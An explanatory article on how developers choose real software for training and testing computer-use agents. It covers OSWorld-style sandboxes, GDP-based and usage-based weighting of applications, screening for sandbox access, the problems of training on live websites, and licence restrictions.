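# Choosing real software for computer-use agent training environments

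## Computer-use environments and the selection problem

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through the interface made for people, by looking at the screen and sending mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. Because it needs no special connection to a program, the same agent can in principle work in a spreadsheet, a hospital record system or a video editor. Developers train and test such agents in copies of software that they can reset to a known state after every attempt. Someone has to install each copy, fill it with believable data and write tasks for it, so developers cannot cover all of the thousands of programs people use at work. The programs they choose determine much of what an agent practises.

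### One task, step by step

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) presents 369 computer tasks, and later projects still use a revised version of them as a common test. In one task, a spreadsheet has a column headed "Names with duplicates" and another headed "Unique Names". The agent has to put each name into the second column once, in the original order.

Before the agent starts, a control program restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) to a saved state, copies in the files the task needs and opens them. In this example, they open in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the whole desktop. It responds with a short line of code for an action, such as clicking at given coordinates, typing text, pressing a key combination, scrolling or dragging. The virtual machine carries out the action, and the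 agent gets a new screenshot.

For the list of names, an agent might select the first column, open the Data menu, find the filter that removes repeated entries and send its output to the second column. It might also type the names in one by one. Either way, it has to see where the list ends, click the right cell and notice if a menu failed to open. The agent sends one special action when it judges the work complete and another when it judges the task impossible, which is the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks. In the original experiments, the loop stopped after 15 steps even if the agent had sent neither. A script then fetches the saved file and checks it. For spreadsheet tasks, the script usually compares the file with a correct version or checks particular properties. How the agent produced the file does not affect the score.

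A screenshot shows only part of a computer's state, so the agent has to remember what it saw earlier. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state, which includes every running process, from the observation, which may be only the window in front. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions.

Some agents also read a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. Sager and colleagues suspect that this makes agents brittle, since many programs supply incomplete descriptions or none. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba and the research group XLANG Lab describe an agent they trained on screenshots alone. This approach makes any program with a visible interface a candidate for a training environment.

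### Environments, tasks and resets

The terms in this field vary, but Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, give definitions that fit most of it. An environment is one or more applications inside an operating system, with a defined starting state of files and running processes, on which an agent acts by keyboard and mouse. A task is a triple

*T* = (*E*, *p*, *V*)

in which *E* is the environment in its starting state, *p* is the instruction in ordinary language and *V* is the verifier, the program or model that turns an attempt into a score. In the example above, *E* is the virtual machine with the list of names open in LibreOffice Calc, *p* is the request to copy each name once, and *V* is the script that inspects the file. One installation of LibreOffice can serve thousands of tasks, each with its own file, instruction and check.

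The software runs in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that cannot affect outside systems. An agent makes many mistakes during training, and in a sandbox it can delete every file without harming the real computer. After each attempt, the environment needs a reset to its starting state, either from a snapshot or by rerunning the set-up scripts. Without a reset, the second attempt at the list of names would start with the column already filled in.

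Changes made in one attempt must not be visible in others running at the same time. The experiments in *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) show that parallel attempts can share one running copy of an application if each has its own private data.

Live websites fail these requirements. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists logins, limits on the number of requests, and a state that outsiders cannot inspect or restore as obstacles. *WebArena* (2023), an early collection of web tasks, also reports problems with CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that keep automated visitors out) and pages whose content changes without warning. It instead hosts its own websites, built from open-source software and filled with data from real ones.

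### What training and testing do with an environment

In reinforcement learning the agent improves on its own attempts. Wang and colleagues use a common form of it. The agent tries the same task several times from the same starting state, and the verifier gives attempt *i* a score *r<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1. The training program then computes how far each attempt stands above or below its group:

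*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the mean score of the group and *σ* its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets an *A* of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, their scores are identical and the agent learns nothing from the group.

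In difficult professional software, an untrained agent may never succeed by trial and error. *Qwen-CUA* collected human demonstrations in computer-aided design tools and the 3D program Blender because agents have trouble learning the necessary expertise from a score at the end of a task.

In distillation, a stronger model attempts the tasks, the verifier selects the successful attempts, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on roughly 2,000 successful trajectories from Kimi-K2.5, a large openly available model. Many projects combine distillation with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues, for instance, first trained their models to imitate 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning.

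Both methods need many environments. The *Qwen-CUA* developers wrote about 40,000 tasks and could run tens of thousands of environments at once. A program that requires a paid licence or a personal account for every copy is awkward to use at that scale, even if it is important.

Testing uses the same setup as training, but the agent does not learn from the tasks. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of tasks the agent completes in full. Developers keep the test tasks separate from the training tasks. They can also exclude whole applications from training, as held-out software, to test whether the agent's skill carries over to programs it has not practised in.

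### Why the choice of software matters

Some of what an agent learns in one program, such as how to scroll, close a dialog box or read a menu, is useful in most others. Some is specific to that program. In 2024, Xie and colleagues asked an agent to reduce the brightness of a picture in the image editor GIMP. The agent did not know which menu held the control and tried menus at random until it ran out of steps. Models have improved a lot since then, and GIMP is well documented. Software for a single trade often has far less written about it, so practice may be the only way for an agent to learn where the controls are.

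Wang and colleagues describe the diversity of the available environments as an upper bound on the diversity of the tasks. However many spreadsheet tasks are added, for example, none will require the agent to rotate and measure a three-dimensional scan. A narrow selection also risks what Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoftwareGym*, call application-specific overfitting, in which the agent gets good at the layouts and conventions of a few programs but its skill does not transfer to others.

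Tests have the same limitation, since a pass rate gives no direct evidence about programs outside the test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), released in June by the group behind OSWorld, is harder than the original and covers a wider range of software, including music notation, audio editing and scientific plotting programs, as well as 31 self-hosted websites. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the new tasks, though it had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the original test.

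It is unclear how much of that drop is due to unfamiliar software, because the new tasks are also far longer. The median task takes a human about 1.6 hours, up from roughly two minutes. The developers blame the failures more on agents losing track of constraints and skipping checks than on clumsy handling of the interface. Even so, the 83.5% score was a very poor measure of computer use in general.

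### Earlier collections and their size

Until recently there was little software to choose from, because collections of interactive environments were so small. Besides WebArena and OSWorld, two others from 2024 became widely known. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) covered phones, and *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) extended the OSWorld framework to Windows.

| Collection | Year | Platform | Applications | Tasks |
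|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 2023 | Self-hosted websites | 6 | 812 |
| OSWorld | 2024 | Mainly Linux desktop | 9 | 369 |
| AndroidWorld | 2024 | Android phone | 20 | 116 templates |
| Windows Agent Arena | 2024 | Windows desktop | 11 | 154 |

The application counts come from Rawles and colleagues and agree with the later counts by Aggarwal and colleagues. (Xie and colleagues themselves list eight programs plus the operating system's basic tools.) The same comparisons include much larger numbers, up to 833 apps for the AndroidControl dataset, but those datasets are recordings of people using software. A model can imitate a recording, but it cannot click on something else and see what happens.

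The interactive collections stayed small because they took so much labour to build. For OSWorld, nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours over more than three months, or nearly five hours per task. A starting state took about an hour to prepare, and a scoring script took about two hours to write and check. The students also needed a separate method for each application to check what an agent had done. They wrote an extension for the code editor VS Code, read the configuration files of the media player VLC, and used a tool to decrypt the account data of the mail program Thunderbird.

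Specialised software needs more preparation. A radiology program is of little use for training without annotated scans, and a business accounting system needs supplier records and a transaction history. Aggarwal and colleagues say this preparation often takes weeks of expert effort per application.

Given the resources required, developers chose software they could get running. For OSWorld, Xie and colleagues wanted a variety of popular, well-supported, open-source programs that ran on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They reported that Windows had 69.5% of the desktop market in 2023 and Linux 3.1%, but Windows and its office programs raised copyright and licensing problems. Rawles and colleagues likewise kept to apps that need no login and store their data on the device. These rules were sensible for a public test, and OSWorld's gave some weight to popularity and variety, but neither set covered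 how much work depends on a program or who does that work.

### The selection problem

In 2026 coding agents took over much of the work of installing, configuring and checking applications, and collections grew roughly tenfold. Two projects have documented how they chose software at this scale. Gym-Anything (Carnegie Mellon University, April 2026) covers 200 applications, and CUA-Gym (University of Hong Kong and the Qwen team, May 2026) covers 110 environments.

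Both projects start from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which describes the tasks and tools of each. Gym-Anything uses about 900 of these occupations. The US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) provides a coarser division of civilian jobs into 22 major groups, such as legal occupations, construction and extraction, and farming, fishing and forestry. With these sources, developers can start from the work people do and then find the programs they use for it.

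Aggarwal and colleagues arrived at a catalogue of about 16,600 programs, but their computing budget allowed for 200, or 1.2%. More generally, a developer has a catalogue of thousands of programs and a budget for tens or hundreds, and must pick the set that produces the most capable agent or the most informative test. No one can measure in advance how well every possible set would do this, so developers rely on four proxies, which conflict with one another.

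Economic weight is an estimate of the economic activity carried out using an application, based on its users' wages and the share of their work it supports. It favours programs used in many occupations. Choosing applications by economic weight alone could therefore produce a set with many similar office programs.

Occupational coverage is the share of occupation groups or work categories that the tasks represent, under a stated counting rule. Splitting 200 program slots evenly across the 22 major groups would give each group about nine. The ninth program for farming, fishing and forestry would then displace a business or finance program with many times its economic weight.

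Niche tools, such as medical image viewers and farm record systems, serve one occupation or a few. They rank low by weight, and adding a second application for a group does not increase the number of groups covered. The reason to include them is that they exercise abilities such as tracing the edge of a tumour through a stack of scans, which has no counterpart in a word processor.

Feasibility is whether a developer can run, reset and score the program in a sandbox. It can conflict with the other criteria, because software that matters a great deal to an occupation may require a paid licence, an employer's credentials or a machine on a factory floor. Microsoft Excel, for example, is too economically important to leave out easily, but it is awkward to copy ten thousand times.

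The two projects handle this last obstacle differently. Aggarwal and colleagues install real applications, and when they can't use a program, they look for the nearest usable one in the same category. Wang and colleagues use 16 real desktop applications and 94 replicas, which are web applications that coding agents wrote to imitate existing products. *Qwen-CUA*, which followed in August 2026, draws on both approaches, using imitation web services alongside real desktop software.

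## Estimating how much economic activity runs through an application

Measuring a program's economic weight requires a dollar figure that no statistical agency publishes. Governments count jobs, wages and output, but not the time an accountant spends in Excel. Aggarwal and colleagues estimate the figure by taking each occupation's share of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year) and dividing it among the programs its workers use. The first numbers in this calculation come from official statistics, but a language model supplies most of the later ones, so the result is much less reliable than a GDP figure normally is.

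### From wages to GDP

The calculation begins with the wage bill of each of 894 O\*NET occupations, which is the number of employees times their mean wage. Both numbers come from the May 2024 edition of the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Because output is larger than wages, Aggarwal and colleagues then scale the wage bill up twice, using the national accounts. They multiply it by the ratio of total compensation (wages plus benefits) to total wages, and then by the ratio of GDP to total compensation. For an occupation with *E* employees and a mean wage of *w*, this gives

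GDP<sub>occ</sub> = *E* × *w* × (*C* / *W*) × (*Y* / *C*) = *E* × *w* × (*Y* / *W*)

where *W*, *C* and *Y* are the national totals for wages, compensation and GDP. Compensation cancels out, which leaves a single multiplier, *Y* / *W*, for every occupation.

Suppose, using hypothetical round numbers, that a country pays $12 trillion in wages and $15 trillion in total compensation and has a GDP of $30 trillion. An occupation with a million workers earning $80,000 each has a wage bill of $80 billion. Scaling from wages to compensation raises this to $100 billion, and scaling from compensation to GDP raises it to $200 billion, or 2.5 times the wage bill. The same multiplier applies to every other occupation.

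The scaling therefore cannot change the order of the occupations. It can't change the order of the programs either, because each program's figure is a sum of shares of the occupational figures. Anyone who wants only a ranking can use wage bills and skip the national accounts.

A single national multiplier also hides differences between industries. A dollar of wages counts the same in an oil refinery, where equipment produces much of the output, as in a primary school, where staff produce most of it. The OEWS survey also leaves out the self-employed and most farms, so the time a farmer spends updating herd records adds nothing to the estimate for the record-keeping program.

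### Building the catalogue

The next step is to find out which programs each occupation uses. Aggarwal and colleagues shuffled the occupations into batches of ten and asked GPT-5 which categories of software each one uses, without giving it a fixed list to choose from. The answers contained 5,584 occupation-category pairs, or about six categories per occupation.

Many categories appeared under several names, so the developers merged names that were identical after clean-up or at least 92% similar and kept the most frequent label. They used Gemini 3 Flash to resolve doubtful cases. They then used a model to list widely used products in each category. This produced the catalogue of about 16,600 products in about 1,400 categories, an average of twelve per category.

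The catalogue needed cleaning because language models put products in the wrong categories and invent products that don't exist. In one pass, a model checked whether each product belonged in its category, to remove errors such as Photoshop being listed as a spreadsheet program. In another, a model with access to Google Search checked that each product existed and was still available.

These passes remove wrong entries but do not find missing ones. Six categories is not many for a hospital administrator, for example, who may use email, a browser, a spreadsheet, a word processor, a scheduling system, patient records and billing software in a single morning. Programs that companies write for their own staff are also likely to be missing, because they have no public product page for a search to find.

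### The attribution formula

Aggarwal and colleagues then divide each occupation's GDP among the products and add up the slices that each product receives:

GDP<sub>software</sub> = Σ<sub>occ</sub> GDP<sub>occ</sub> × *p*<sub>computer</sub> × *s*<sub>category</sub> × *s*<sub>software</sub>

The factor *p*<sub>computer</sub> is the fraction of the occupation's work that involves computers. The category share, *s*<sub>category</sub>, is the fraction of that computer work done in one kind of software, such as spreadsheets. The product share, *s*<sub>software</sub>, is the fraction of the category's work done in one product, such as Excel. Within an occupation, the category shares must add up to about 1, and so must the product shares within each category.

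| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Employment and mean wage | Official survey (OEWS) |
| Multiplier from wages to GDP | Official national accounts |
| Categories and products | Language models, partly with web search |
| *p*<sub>computer</sub> | Language model, within bounds set by O\*NET scores |
| *s*<sub>category</sub> | Language model with web search |
| *s*<sub>software</sub> | Language model with web search |

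The paper is inconsistent about *p*<sub>computer</sub>. Its main text says the fraction is available from occupational surveys, but in its appendix a model sets the value and the survey scores only limit the range. The appendix is more plausible, because O\*NET's scores rate how important computers are to a job and how much skill they demand. Neither rating is a share of the work, so someone or something has to convert the ratings into one.

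Here is a worked example, again with invented numbers. Take the occupation worth $200 billion and suppose that 60% of its work involves computers, that spreadsheets account for 40% of the computer work, and that one product has 70% of the spreadsheet work. The product receives

$200 billion × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = $33.6 billion

from this occupation. The calculation repeats for every other occupation that uses the product, and the sum is its economic weight. This has nothing to do with what the software's maker earns. A free program can have an enormous weight.

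### How far the estimate can move

Nobody has measured the shares of 0.4 and 0.7 in the example, and other values would look just as reasonable. The table shows the amount attributed to the product when the category share varies from 0.2 to 0.5 and the product share from 0.5 to 0.8, with everything else unchanged.

| | Product share 0.5 | Product share 0.7 | Product share 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category share 0.2** | $12.0bn | $16.8bn | $19.2bn |
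| **Category share 0.4** | $24.0bn | $33.6bn | $38.4bn |
| **Category share 0.5** | $30.0bn | $42.0bn | $48.0bn |

The highest figure is four times the lowest. If the computer fraction could also be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, the range widens to between $10 billion and $56 billion. With errors this large, we can't tell whether a program estimated at $34 billion really ranks above one estimated at $25 billion.

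Errors matter less for programs that many occupations use. Suppose the model's estimate for each occupation is off by 50%, randomly too high or too low. If a program's total comes equally from 100 occupations, most of these errors cancel, and the total is off by only about 5% (50% divided by the square root of 100). For a niche tool used in one occupation, the error stays at 50%. The estimate is least reliable for specialised programs, where a developer has the fewest other ways to check it.

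Some errors do not cancel when estimates are added up across more occupations. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about a famous product may overrate it in every occupation. Omitting a category also inflates the shares of the others, since the shares must add up to 1.

Ranking categories before products reduces the problem. In the worked example, spreadsheets receive $200 billion × 0.6 × 0.4 = $48 billion, whichever spreadsheet program people prefer, so errors in the product share don't affect this figure. A category ranking is often all a developer needs, especially if the leading product is closed and another from the same category will replace it. The developer can also easily repeat the allocation with several models and see which categories stay near the top.

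Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They say their method gives a reasonable ranking of what matters more, not precise dollar amounts, and that other methods may estimate the shares better. They also warn that nobody should cite their product ranking as a source. Readers may overlook this warning because some figures look exact, such as the $79.5 billion attributed to the Bloomberg Terminal, a subscription service for financial data.

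### What a wage-based weight favours

Microsoft Excel, Microsoft Word, Google Chrome, Microsoft Outlook and Visual Studio Code rank highest in the estimate. The kind of program is more informative than the exact order, which is weak evidence. On the project's website, Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the dominance of these programs to the large number of occupations that use them.

Because the formula sums across occupations, widely used programs almost inevitably outrank specialist ones. A calendar program that takes up 1% of computer work in occupations worth $20 trillion, where half of all work involves computers, would have a weight of $100 billion. A specialist program that takes up 70% of the computer work in a $50 billion occupation, where the computer fraction is 0.6, would have a weight of $21 billion, about a fifth as much. This is partly why Aggarwal and colleagues fill only some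 of their slots strictly by weight.

Pay has a similar effect. If two occupations have equally many workers who use computers equally often, but one earns three times as much, its software gets three times the weight. A specialist program can therefore rank high if its users earn enough, as the Bloomberg Terminal does. Software for lower-paid workers, such as care workers and school assistants, doesn't get this boost.

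The weight also treats every minute of computer work in an occupation as equally valuable. For example, a pharmacist may use a program for thirty seconds to check whether two drugs are dangerous to take together, and the weight counts only those thirty seconds, no matter how important the answer is.

The weight estimates how much economic activity passes through a program today, but a developer choosing training environments wants to know how much an agent would add by learning the program. Multiplying the weight by the increase in the share of the work that the agent can do would give a better estimate. For example, raising that share by two percentage points in a $50 billion program would be worth $1 billion, while raising it by twenty points in a $10 billion program would be worth $2 billion, before subtracting the cost of checking the agent's work.

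Gains do differ this much between programs. Aggarwal and colleagues spent the same $25 per program on distillation into their two-billion-parameter model. With full-length attempts, the model's average score (out of 100) rose from 0 to 18.2 in OpenEMR, a medical record system, but only from 0 to 3.3 in 3D Slicer, a program for medical images. Four programs are too few to estimate a correction factor for the thousands of others, but the experiment does show that economic weight alone is a poor guide to how much a given amount of training will improve a model.

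Agents may have the least room to improve in the most heavily weighted programs. Claude Opus 4.8 already completes most of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which includes several of these programs. The formula also counts the hours programmers spend in a code editor, even though an agent often doesn't need the screen there because it can change the files directly.

Finally, the wage and occupation data are from the US, and other countries have different mixes of jobs and leading products. CUA-Gym, several of whose developers work at Alibaba, includes imitations of WeChat, the seller's side of the shopping site Taobao, and China's railway booking site 12306. A ranking based on US wages probably wouldn't put any of these near the top, although hundreds of millions of people use them.

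### Employment counts and O\*NET's software lists

The simplest alternative is to count workers instead of wages. For example, if a million clerks earned $40,000 each and 250,000 lawyers earned $200,000 each, the lawyers would have the larger wage bill, at $50 billion to $40 billion, but there would be four times as many clerks. The OEWS survey reports both employment and wages, so a developer can compute both rankings from the same data and see which programs depend on the choice. Employment is the better weight if the aim is an agent that helps as many workers as possible. However, office programs still dominate under this weighting, and the shares are still uncertain.

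A developer could also weight occupations by their expected size instead of their past size, using the job projections for 2025 to 2035 in the latest edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* (2026). For most programs this would make little difference. The May 2024 wages in Gym-Anything are more than two years old, but an occupation's wage bill usually changes by only a few per cent a year. A different guess at a category share can double the result, so a developer with time to update only one input would gain more from updating the software shares.

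O\*NET also lists the software used in each occupation, grouping example products by category and flagging those that employers often mention in job advertisements. Because people maintain these lists, they are a useful check on a catalogue that a language model built. If O\*NET lists a kind of software for an occupation and the catalogue has none, the catalogue is probably missing something.

The lists are less useful as weights because they don't show what share of their time workers spend in each program. Counting the occupations that list a program gives a browser that someone opens for ten minutes a day the same weight as a design program that stays open all day. Job advertisements are also biased, since employers tend to mention the tools they can't assume applicants know. O\*NET changes over time, so a project should record which version it used. Wang and colleagues note that they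 consulted it on 6 May 2026.

### Observed AI use as a weight

For CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues instead used O\*NET to link the SOC major groups to categories of web application. They linked legal occupations, for instance, to document signing, case management and legal research. Some categories, such as communication software, serve several groups.

Their published mapping has rows for 13 of the 22 SOC major groups, plus one for "Government and Civil Service", which is not an SOC major group. Farming, construction, production and protective services are among the nine groups with no row. Some software for these occupations may still have been included incidentally through other categories.

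To decide how many applications each category should get, they turned to the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the AI model Claude. If *f<sub>c</sub>* is the frequency of use for category *c*, its weight is

*w<sub>c</sub>* = *f<sub>c</sub>* / Σ *f<sub>c′</sub>*

with the sum running over all the selected categories. A category with a weight of 0.06 would get about 6% of the effort. Categories below a cutoff of about 1% got nothing, and within each of the others, Wang and colleagues took applications in order of use until the category's budget ran out. They also added some less common applications for variety. The finished list has ten social and publishing sites, against seven applications for health care and law together, one of which is the expenses program Expensify.

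The June 2026 edition of the index classifies conversations with Claude by task, by the occupation that typically performs the task, by purpose and by output, such as a report or an email draft (Anthropic, 2026). It has no category for the program the user was working in. A request to tidy a list of customers might concern Excel, Salesforce or a few lines of pasted text. The index therefore measures neither how often people use each program nor how they divide their time among programs. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a source of "empirical software-usage frequencies" and expect the result to approximate how knowledge workers divide their time among kinds of application. Converting such requests into a frequency for customer-management software takes another step, which they do not spell out.

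A language model does the classifying here too. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) produced its measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. This is still more reliable than asking a model how accountants spend their day, because the transcripts record what people did.

Claude's users and their tasks are far from representative of the economy, though. According to the June edition, computer and mathematical work makes up roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of US employment. Management accounts for 4% of sessions and 7% of employment, and physical occupations such as construction are also under-represented. Between 35% and 50% of chat conversations are personal, depending on the day of the week. A wage-based weight excludes personal use, so the two methods can give a travel site different weights without either being wrong.

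The date of the sample matters more for these data than for wages. When CUA-Gym came out in May 2026, the latest edition was from March, and Anthropic (2026) had sampled its conversations from 5 to 12 February. In the June edition, which draws on continuous sampling, requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Weights from a single week in February could therefore easily underrate accounting software. Users are changing too, and recent ones bring tasks from lower-paid work than early adopters did. The June edition is still the latest, as Anthropic last updated the index on 26 June 2026.

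### Why usage follows existing ability

People return to an AI model for the tasks it does well and stop asking about the ones it gets wrong. A count of their requests therefore depends both on how much of a task there is to do and on how good the AI already is at it. This is the main bias in such counts, and fresher or larger samples would not remove it.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) compares about 207,000 Claude research sessions with estimates of how scientists spend their working time. Data analysis took up 33.7% of the sessions but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Scientists in an accompanying survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

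The gap is much wider at the extremes. The study had a language model score tasks by how capable AI should be of doing them. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean-language summary on a PyTorch community forum, the top fifth of tasks had two to four times as much Claude use as expected from the time scientists spend on them. The bottom fifth, which includes most physical tasks, had almost no Claude use. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that the heavy use was not on the problems scientists call hardest.

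Science is only one field, and the capability scores are estimates. But if other work follows the same pattern, weighting by AI usage can badly distort the choice of software. Suppose two kinds of program take up equal amounts of working time, but AI use is three times the expected level in one and a tenth of the expected level in the other. A usage weight would favour the first by thirty to one. With a 1% cutoff, the second might get no environment, so agents would get no practice in it and people would still have no reason to use AI for it. If no agent can operate a radiologist's image viewer, for example, the hours spent in it won't appear in the logs.

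One company's figures are hard to check against another's. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that a handful of laboratories hold the data on real AI use, and that the public datasets lean towards casual conversation.

Weighting by usage data makes sense for a developer who wants to improve an agent at what its customers already ask for. To find new abilities to train, it would be more useful to look for work that takes up a lot of people's time but rarely shows up in AI use. Someone still has to check the results by hand, because much of that work is physical and no software would let an agent do it.

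## Screening applications for sandbox access

Developers cannot run some of the programs with the highest estimated economic weight in a sandbox. Aggarwal and colleagues give the examples of the Bloomberg Terminal, Salesforce (a system for sales and customer records) and Epic (a hospital record system). Developers therefore screen the catalogue for sandbox access before they build anything. In Gym-Anything, this screen removed about four-fifths of the products.

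### The questions in order

The screen consists of seven questions. Aggarwal and colleagues answered the first four by labelling each product by operating system, price, interface and means of installation. A separate access check covered the last three.

| Question | A product passes if | Products that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run on a supported system? | It runs on Windows, Linux or Android | Mac-only programs |
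| Is it free? | It has a free version that is more than a trial | Programs available only by purchase or subscription |
| Does it have a graphical interface? | People can use it without a command line | Command-line tools |
| Can the developer host it? | It installs in a sandbox or on the developer's own server | Services that run only in the vendor's cloud |
| Does it work without an account? | An account is unnecessary or optional | Slack, Zoom |
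| Does it work without an organisation's credentials? | An individual can open it | Epic; Slate, a university admissions system |
| Does it work without special hardware? | The hardware is unnecessary, or software can simulate it | AndroidAPS, which controls insulin pumps; programs tied to computer-controlled (CNC) cutting machines |

Screening starts with the operating system because the sandbox has to start it, capture its screen and send it input before any program can run. Each additional operating system needs its own setup for these tasks.

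Price matters because training runs many copies of a program at once. Aggarwal and colleagues ran more than 400 environments simultaneously. At a hypothetical price of $600 a year per copy, 400 copies would cost $240,000 a year. Trials don't solve the problem because they often expire before a project ends.

An agent can operate a command-line program by typing commands, so it gets no practice in reading a screen or finding a menu, even though the program may be very useful to it.

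Whoever hosts the program controls its data. If the developer hosts it, a script can load a thousand fake customer records and restore the database after the agent deletes half of them. If a vendor hosts it, the developer can change only what the vendor allows, and the vendor may redesign the pages during a training run.

Even a free account is a serious obstacle at this scale. If all attempts share one account, each agent sees the messages and files that the others leave. Separate accounts avoid this, but someone has to open thousands of them and confirm an email address or phone number for each, and the vendor may still close them as suspected spam.

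An organisation's credentials are harder to get. Epic's customers are hospitals and clinics, so an individual developer can't simply sign up. A hospital that lent out its login would expose real patient records to an agent that learns by trial and error.

Physical hardware can't be copied. A developer can't start 400 milling machines from a saved file, and if an agent breaks a cutting tool in one attempt, the tool is still broken in the next.

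### From 16,600 products to 3,400

Aggarwal and colleagues report that 8,013 products pass the access check, which covers only accounts, credentials and hardware. About 3,400 pass every condition.

| Result | Products | Share of catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Fail the access check: organisational account | 4,651 | 28% |
| Fail the access check: free account | 3,279 | 20% |
| Fail the access check: hardware | about 661 | 4% |
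| Pass the access check | 8,013 | 48% |
| Pass every condition | about 3,400 | 20% |

Roughly 4,600 products need no account, credentials or special hardware but are screened out because of their price, interface, operating system or hosting. An expensive engineering program that runs on a desktop without a login would be one example. The paper doesn't break this group down by reason, so it is unclear how many of them a developer with money for licences could add.

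The counts for the three reasons for failing the access check add up to 8,591, the total number of failures, so each product seems to have only one recorded reason. Many products probably fail for more than one. For example, a hospital system may need both credentials and a paid contract. Solving one problem would therefore recover fewer products than the table lists for it.

Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, made these judgements using Google Search. It assessed the most permissive version of each product. NinjaTrader, a program for trading futures, passes because its free simulation mode works without a login. This rule is sensible if the simulation resembles the real work, but it raises the count, because a product can pass even when the features its users need for their jobs are in a version that fails.

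The description of the screen gives no error rate. If the model was wrong about 5% of the products it accepted and 5% of those it rejected, about 400 accepted products would be unusable and about 430 rejected products would be usable. An unusable product is discovered as soon as a coding agent tries to install it, but a wrongly rejected one can go unnoticed because nobody tries to install it. A person should therefore check the few dozen rejected products with the highest economic weight, which would cover the most serious mistakes.

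### Live websites as training grounds

Many of the products that fail are websites anyone can visit, but Wang and colleagues reject training agents on the live sites because of logins, request limits and a state that outsiders cannot set, inspect or restore.

*WebHarbor* (2026), which rebuilt 153 websites for offline use, found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test of 136 live websites. It also found that about 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager, an older test on 15 sites, were out of date because the sites had changed.

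Blocked attempts do more damage in training than in testing, because the agent learns from them. Suppose an agent tries a task four times and does the right things in three attempts, but a CAPTCHA stops one of the three. The scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. By the formula given earlier, the blocked attempt gets

*A* = (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1

which is the same as the attempt that really went wrong. Without the CAPTCHA, the scores would have been 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the same actions would have received an *A* of about +0.6. Training now makes good actions less likely.

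Live sites also give agents little practice at tasks that require a login. An agent that practises ordering, booking or changing account settings on a real site makes real orders, bookings and changes, and nobody can undo them thousands of times a day. According to *WebHarbor*'s comparison, neither Online-Mind2Web nor WebVoyager requires the agent to log in. Of the 3,518 tasks on *WebHarbor*'s rebuilt sites, 1,117 require a login and 1,253 make a lasting change to the site's data.

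Training on live websites is nevertheless possible. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 412 demonstrations from 70 websites, then used reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks on real sites. The model completed 67.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and 64.0% of those in DeepShop, which tests online shopping searches. It outperformed the far larger model that supplied its demonstrations.

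They built a browser system that reloads failed pages, handles timeouts and records whether the site or the agent caused a failure. They removed tasks on unstable or little-visited websites from their initial pool of 292,000. They couldn't see the sites' databases, so they had GPT-4.1 judge each finished attempt from its screenshots and history. A typical training run needed 43,200 judgements and cost about $545, until they trained a small judge of their own.

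This is good evidence that live training works for finding information on popular, stable sites, but weak evidence that it works behind a login, since *WebHarbor*'s comparison lists DeepShop as another test without logins. Removing the little-visited sites also removed the part of the web where specialised occupational tools are most likely to be.

The two projects' figures for Online-Mind2Web are hard to reconcile. If sites blocked 38% of the tasks for everyone, no agent could complete more than 62%, yet Yang and colleagues report 67.0%. Blocking presumably varies with the browser, the network and the date, so two developers who test the same agent on the same live sites may get different scores.

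*WEBSERV* (2025), which describes a self-hosted web environment, reports that legal constraints at its developers' company ruled out large-scale experiments on commercial sites, because the sites' terms of service restrict automated interaction.

### Licence terms

Installed software comes with terms too, and a program that costs nothing may still restrict how many copies a developer can run or what the developer can use them for.

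Apple's licence has for years allowed macOS to run only on Apple's own computers, with at most two additional copies in virtual machines on each Mac. At that rate, 400 parallel environments would need 200 Macs. This makes it expensive to train agents in Mac-only programs such as the video editor Final Cut Pro. Microsoft's standard Windows 11 licence has no such hardware rule, but it treats every virtual machine as a separate device that needs its own licence.

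Other licence clauses restrict what customers may use the software for. Oracle's database licences have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without its consent, and Microsoft has had a similar clause for its database SQL Server. A developer who trains an agent in such a program might be unable to publish the agent's score without the vendor's consent. Since 2023, Microsoft's consumer services agreement has barred people from using its AI services, or data from them, to build or improve another AI service. As vendors add AI assistants to ordinary office programs, such a clause can become relevant even when the task given to the agent has nothing to do with AI.

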